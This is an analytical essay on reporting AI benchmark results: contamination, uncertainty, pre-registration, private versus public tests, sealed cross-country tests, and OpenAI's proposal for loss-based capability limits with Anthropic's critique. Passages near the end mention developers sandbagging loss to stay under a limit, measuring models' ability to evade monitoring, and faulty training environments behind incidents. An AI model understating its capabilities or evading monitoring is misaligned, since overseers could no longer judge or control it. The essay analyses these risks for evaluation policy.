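NIST intends AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, for voluntary adoption. *Best Practice* (2026), the advice for outside evaluators that the testing bodies of nine countries and the EU published in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cited the draft. One of the more useful rules in *Best Practice* is that an evaluator should mark every model's answers in the same way, but may use different prompts and settings if the aim is to find the best that each model can do. Under that rule, both of ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra were legitimate, as long as readers knew the aim of each. But *Best Practice* doesn't cover how to interpret results,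 so it doesn't help with converting ratings into months.

STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) goes further on interpretation by asking developers to explain how test results informed their decisions. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits, and includes a three-page template. The first version covers only chemical and biological tests.

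The Oxford-led checklist, from the review of 445 benchmark papers, is mainly for people who build tests. It advises them to discuss the limits of reusing old questions. Following that advice would have drawn attention to the problem with AIME's calculator-free arithmetic.

Ganhotra wants "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and would apply the rule to companies' private tests too. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what was in the test. Without knowing the number of tasks, outsiders can't judge whether the 4.6-point difference was luck. If the test has 100 tasks and the models' errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 6.4 points and could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 2 points and the improvement would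 probably be real.

The two binding regimes, in the EU and California, are narrower. Several leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. The code's Appendix 3 requires tests to have internal validity (the result is sound under test conditions), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Developers send their full reports to the European Commission and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California requires public summaries and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with a start date of January 2027, has similar aims. None of these rules would normally apply to a coding score in a launch post or to a government's estimate of how far behind a rival is.

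### A minimum list

The proposals overlap a good deal. Together with the cases of Astra, Llama 4, o3, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, they suggest nine things a report should state.

| What to state | Where it would have helped | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | High GPQA scores presented as "graduate-level reasoning" | Readers drop the qualification |
| Items and version | Astra's apparent fall from 61 to 57 on a rebuilt index | Nobody has found the faulty items yet |
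| Contamination checks | SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes several models could recite | The model learned from an item but can't recite it |
| Set-up and budget | Astra's 99.9% and 62.7% on the same puzzle games | No set-up tried brings out the model's best |
| Uncertainty | Astra's lead of one or two questions on GPQA Diamond | The test is biased, which a margin of error doesn't show |
| All tests, chosen in advance | Kimi K3's launch table, which had no hacking tests | The developer tries the tests privately first |
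| Results on held-out tests | DeepSeek V4's 74% on a public coding test and 44% on a private one | The hidden questions are faulty |
| Funding and access | OpenAI's ownership of most FrontierMath problems | The tester hopes for future contracts |
| Decisions the result can't support | Votes on web pages cited against regulation | Readers ignore the warning |

Some of these disclosures need more than a sentence to be useful. For contamination, a developer should give the share of benchmark items it found in its training data and a second score that excludes them.

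The right margin of error depends on the claim. If a model gets the same GPQA Diamond questions right every time, its score on that benchmark is certain, but the score is still only an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions. NIST's AI 800-3, a companion document to the draft, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a more detailed statistical model can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

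An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton University on the AI 800-2 draft, argues that accuracy is necessary but not enough. Two models could both average 80% if one solves the same 80% of tasks every time and the other has an 80% chance of solving each task. A user who needs five successes in a row would get them on 80% of tasks with the first model but only 33% with the second. One extra line giving the share of tasks solved on every attempt would show the difference.

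Choosing tests in advance matters because a company's model can come first on many of them by luck. If two equally good models take 35 tests, each will come first on about half. A launch post that showed only one model's wins would make that model appear to have won every test. Developers also run benchmarks throughout training, so a list published the day before launch is weak evidence that they chose the tests before seeing results. An outside tester who fixes the list before seeing the model is easier to trust, and CAISI says it did this for DeepSeek V4.

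Even an honest report can be wrong. Epoch AI disclosed its estimate of how many FrontierMath problems were faulty, but only a new review of the problems revealed that the estimate was far too low. If every report states which version of the test it used, readers can at least find out which results a later correction affects.

### Rewriting "China is eight months behind"

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 could be restated like this:

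> In May 2026 CAISI, a US government agency, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, an American model eight months older. The estimate is an average over five fields, on tests CAISI says it chose in advance. V4 came within four points of GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, on three math competitions. It was more than 30 points behind on hacking, abstract puzzles and a private programming test. Models had seen some answers to one public test, SWE-bench Verified. CAISI ran V4 in its own general-purpose software, with a limit of one million tokens on the hacking and private programming tests. Random error in V4's rating could change the estimated lag by about half a month, but using other tests could change it by several months. DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag was three to six months. CAISI is publicly funded, and it didn't need DeepSeek's permission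 because anyone can download V4. The result covers one company's public model. It can't show when China will catch up, how good unreleased models are or whether chip controls work, and it is no reason to shorten safety tests.

This is too long for a headline or a minister's speech. A shorter version could be "A leading Chinese model matches an American one from eight months earlier on a US agency's tests, but is nearly level at math and far behind at hacking."

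CAISI had already published most of the facts in the long version. The original sentence is misleading mainly because it treats one model as "China" and presents a past measurement as the current gap, which encourages readers to take it as the time left before China catches up. If testers wrote the short version themselves, officials and reporters would have less reason to invent one.

The short version also makes it easier to see which number matters for a decision. A hospital's security staff need to know the lag in hacking, while a company buying software for mathematical work needs to know the lag in math, and the eight-month average may be wrong for both.

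### Secret questions and public methods

Developers may train on a benchmark's questions if the tester publishes them, but outsiders can't check the answer key if the tester keeps them hidden. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, answers and scoring thresholds, and the design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

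The SAT, an American university entrance exam, already works roughly like this. Its makers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST has long run its face-recognition tests on images that the companies being tested never see. Stanford publishes nearly everything about its HELM benchmark, while the data company Scale AI keeps the questions and many design details of its SEAL benchmark private. Truong and colleagues worry that a private company could shape such a test to suit its paying clients.

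Test questions are harder to keep secret from AI companies than from students. A student may remember a few questions, but a tester who uses a company's model over the internet has to send the company every question in full, and the company can store them. NIST plans to test models on data their developers have not seen, but PYMNTS reports that the programme will start with models that interpret images. The programme therefore won't settle disputes about coding or hacking soon.

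The hybrid design leaves one serious gap because outsiders can't see the answer key, which is part of the private content. People who read only the design documents could not have discovered FrontierMath's errors. A tester could partly close this gap by publishing a random sample of questions with their answers after each round and replacing those questions. If 10% of the answers to a 500-question test are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one wrong answer. Reviewers would still have to recognise the errors, and FrontierMath's first reviewers missed most of them. For very hard questions, the tester would probably also have to give a few independent experts the whole set in confidence.

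Some uncertainty about the scoring can also discourage gaming. Truong and colleagues cite economic research in which an employer tells workers that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting their results, which gives them a reason to put effort into everything. A tester could announce ten fields and decide only afterwards how much each counts. But the final index would then depend partly on chance, and a government that lost might reject it.

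### Tests that rivals could trust

Chinese officials have little reason to accept an American agency's word about Chinese models, and vice versa. The international network that published *Best Practice* includes the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Chinese testers had no part in writing its advice, though they can follow it because it is public.

Sealed tests could remove some of the distrust. Suppose American and Chinese testers each write 200 questions. Each side adds a long random string to its file and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Both sides publish their fingerprints before testing begins, then release the files and random strings afterwards so that anyone can recompute the fingerprints. Changing even one character would almost certainly produce a different fingerprint, so if either side swapped its questions after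 seeing the results, the other could detect it. The random string prevents the other side from checking guesses about the questions against the published fingerprint.

Sealing the questions proves that neither side changed them, but not that they are fair. The Americans might choose mostly hacking questions and the Chinese mostly math. Separate scores for each side's half would expose this. If a Chinese model were equally far behind on both halves, neither side could easily blame the other's choice of questions.

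Access to the models would be harder to arrange. American agencies can run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers without revealing the test questions. The best American models run on their developers' servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access from China. Chinese testers would need an exception, and any secret test would be revealed to the developer when they ran it. The two countries could instead use an isolated computer that both had inspected, perhaps in a third country, but a company would have to trust that computer with a model worth billions of dollars.

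Disputes over AI measurements have a precedent in nuclear testing. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Part of the problem was that rock at the main Soviet site carried the waves better than rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look bigger. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. This helped bring the treaty into force in 1990, as did better relations between the governments. An AI model's ability is harder to measure than an explosion, which has a single physical size, but in both disputes the measurement suits one side's conditions better than the other's.

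Rivals could also agree on a common measure without testing together. Epoch AI calculates its general index from 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, so no single test decides the result. The benchmarks still include SWE-bench Verified and the original, faulty version of FrontierMath alongside the corrected one. The index is useful for tracking many models over several years, but a government whose models scored badly would have many grounds to dispute it.

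### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a common measure that needs no exam questions, namely how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the results for successive OpenAI models. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

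Before a model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, developers train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Loss is therefore the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both are better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

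Pachocki proposed that developers go beyond publishing scores and adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) links the proposal's timing to two events that had alarmed researchers that month: an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and METR had reported that research at Anthropic was speeding up.

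Loss is useful as a common measure because it needs no answer key and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a set of exam questions. It also reflects gains from better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But developers measure it in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same million characters equally well, but one splits the text into 250,000 tokens and the other into 200,000. Their losses per token might be 1.6 and 2.0, which give perplexities of about 5 and 7.4. Multiplying each loss by its number of tokens gives a total of 400,000 for both models, so dividing the total by the number of characters would remove the apparent difference.

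That correction works only if both developers use the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic don't, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of their curves are comparable as a result. Even the shape of OpenAI's curve is uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text during the period and used only a small amount of unseen text. The researcher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement partly produced the shape, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

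Without a common text, each developer could promise to stay within a certain distance of its own previous model. But this would tend to preserve the current ranking, so a developer in second place would have little reason to accept it.

### When a limit depends on a score

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

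One problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

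Mowshowitz sees the same problem in OpenAI's curve, which places GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together even though they were released almost three years apart. An official who judged OpenAI by this curve would have thought it was making no progress while it developed reasoning models.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing its training methods. A limit on loss, like a legal threshold, would therefore give developers a reason to make their models look weak. If the limit used a score that companies also advertise, their wish to attract customers would partly offset this incentive, because they could hardly advertise a high score and report a low one to a regulator. But few customers know what loss is, so reporting a bad one would do a developer little harm.

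The remaining drawback is that a cap on the first stage would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

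Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to make all four look low at once, especially if outsiders ran the tests. The measures could accompany Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal that developers wait for a period before internally using a new model that advances the frontier to build stronger AI.

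These objections may suit Anthropic, which had not published its loss curve until OpenAI did. But anyone can check the comparison of o3 and GPT-4.5 against the models' public results, and Pachocki had proposed using loss alongside other measurements. The two companies disagree less than headlines about a rejected speed limit suggest.

Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Exam questions can't measure the three things it proposed tracking, but outsiders would depend on the company's records.

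METR's work at Anthropic is an example of such access. METR accepted that Anthropic could remove non-public information, but kept the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing evidence mattered to the conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Kahn adds that Anthropic didn't let METR assess how computing power was divided between making models more capable and making them safer. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps in the evidence are. An evaluator should insist on at least about this much disclosure when a developer controls access.

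### Whether readers would use the information

OpenAI disclosed its altered ARC-AGI-3 settings in a footnote, and many reporters left them out. CAISI published its full table on DeepSeek, and the Secretary of Commerce still summarised it as "trailing far behind". METR put the speed-up at Anthropic anywhere from 30% to a tripling, but its best estimate, a doubling, became the headline. These cases suggest that caveats often fail to prevent misreadings, but they are a biased sample because nobody reports the misreadings that a caveat did prevent.

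Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether fuller reports change how people read AI scores. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. The epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2014) removed flattering language from summaries of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main outcome. They randomly gave 300 clinicians either an original or a rewritten summary. Readers of the originals rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10, and readers of the rewritten versions at 2.9. The difference is modest, but changing the wording alone produced it, even among clinicians.

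An evaluation report should state the funder's name and what power the funder had, such as seeing the questions or blocking publication, because the name alone can lead readers to dismiss sound results. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors put more trust in rigorous trials, but their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the government had, even if the trial was equally rigorous. A reader who sees that OpenAI funded FrontierMath could likewise dismiss sound results.

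A score from a developer's own set-up closely resembles the adjusted profit figures that companies often devise and announce. Since 2003, American rules have required companies to show how these figures relate to the official ones. In an experiment by W. Brooke Elliott (2006), an adjusted figure that the company emphasised influenced amateur investors, but less so when they also saw a side-by-side comparison with the official figure. This is fairly good support for printing a standard-harness score next to a developer's own score, instead of putting the difference in a footnote.

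Registering tests in advance may change their results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became common, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

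Rules also need enforcement. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) found that only 41% of 4,209 clinical trials met a legal US deadline for reporting results. A voluntary list for AI developers would probably do worse, unless customers or journals refused to use scores reported without the listed information.

A cheap experiment could test whether the nine statements change how readers respond to a score. Researchers could give officials or investors the same score with or without the statements, then ask how far ahead they think the leader is and what they would do. About 350 participants, split evenly between the two versions, would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

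### Cost, delay and rivals

Running 50 long hacking exercises ten times each on Claude Opus 4.6 would cost more than $40,000 at UK AISI's price of about $85 an attempt. This is trivial for a leading developer but a lot for an academic group. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Much of the list costs almost nothing to report, though, because testers already know their own software, budget, funding and version. The full list makes most sense for scores that support a share sale, a law or a claim about a rival country, while a short note would do for a hobbyist's comparison.

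A more serious objection is that the list could delay independent assessments. Chip shares fell within two days of Kimi K3's launch, while the British and American assessment of its hacking ability took a week. If independent testers waited until they could complete every item, the developer's launch post would go unchecked for even longer. So the list should apply to the launch post first. Independent testers can publish early and mark the missing items, as the two agencies did by calling their assessment preliminary.

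Better reports could also encourage racing, since in some models of a race, accurate news that two rivals are close makes both cut back on safety. Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent this, because rivals will guess, and their guesses may be worse than the truth. A report can instead leave out some of what rivals could learn from it: how capable the model is, how the tester measured that, and how the developer built the model. The nine statements require the measurement method but hardly any detail about how the developer built the model, which would help a competitor most. For the most sensitive abilities, an evaluator could publish its methods and whether the model crossed an agreed limit, and give the exact score only to the governments that agreed to the limit.
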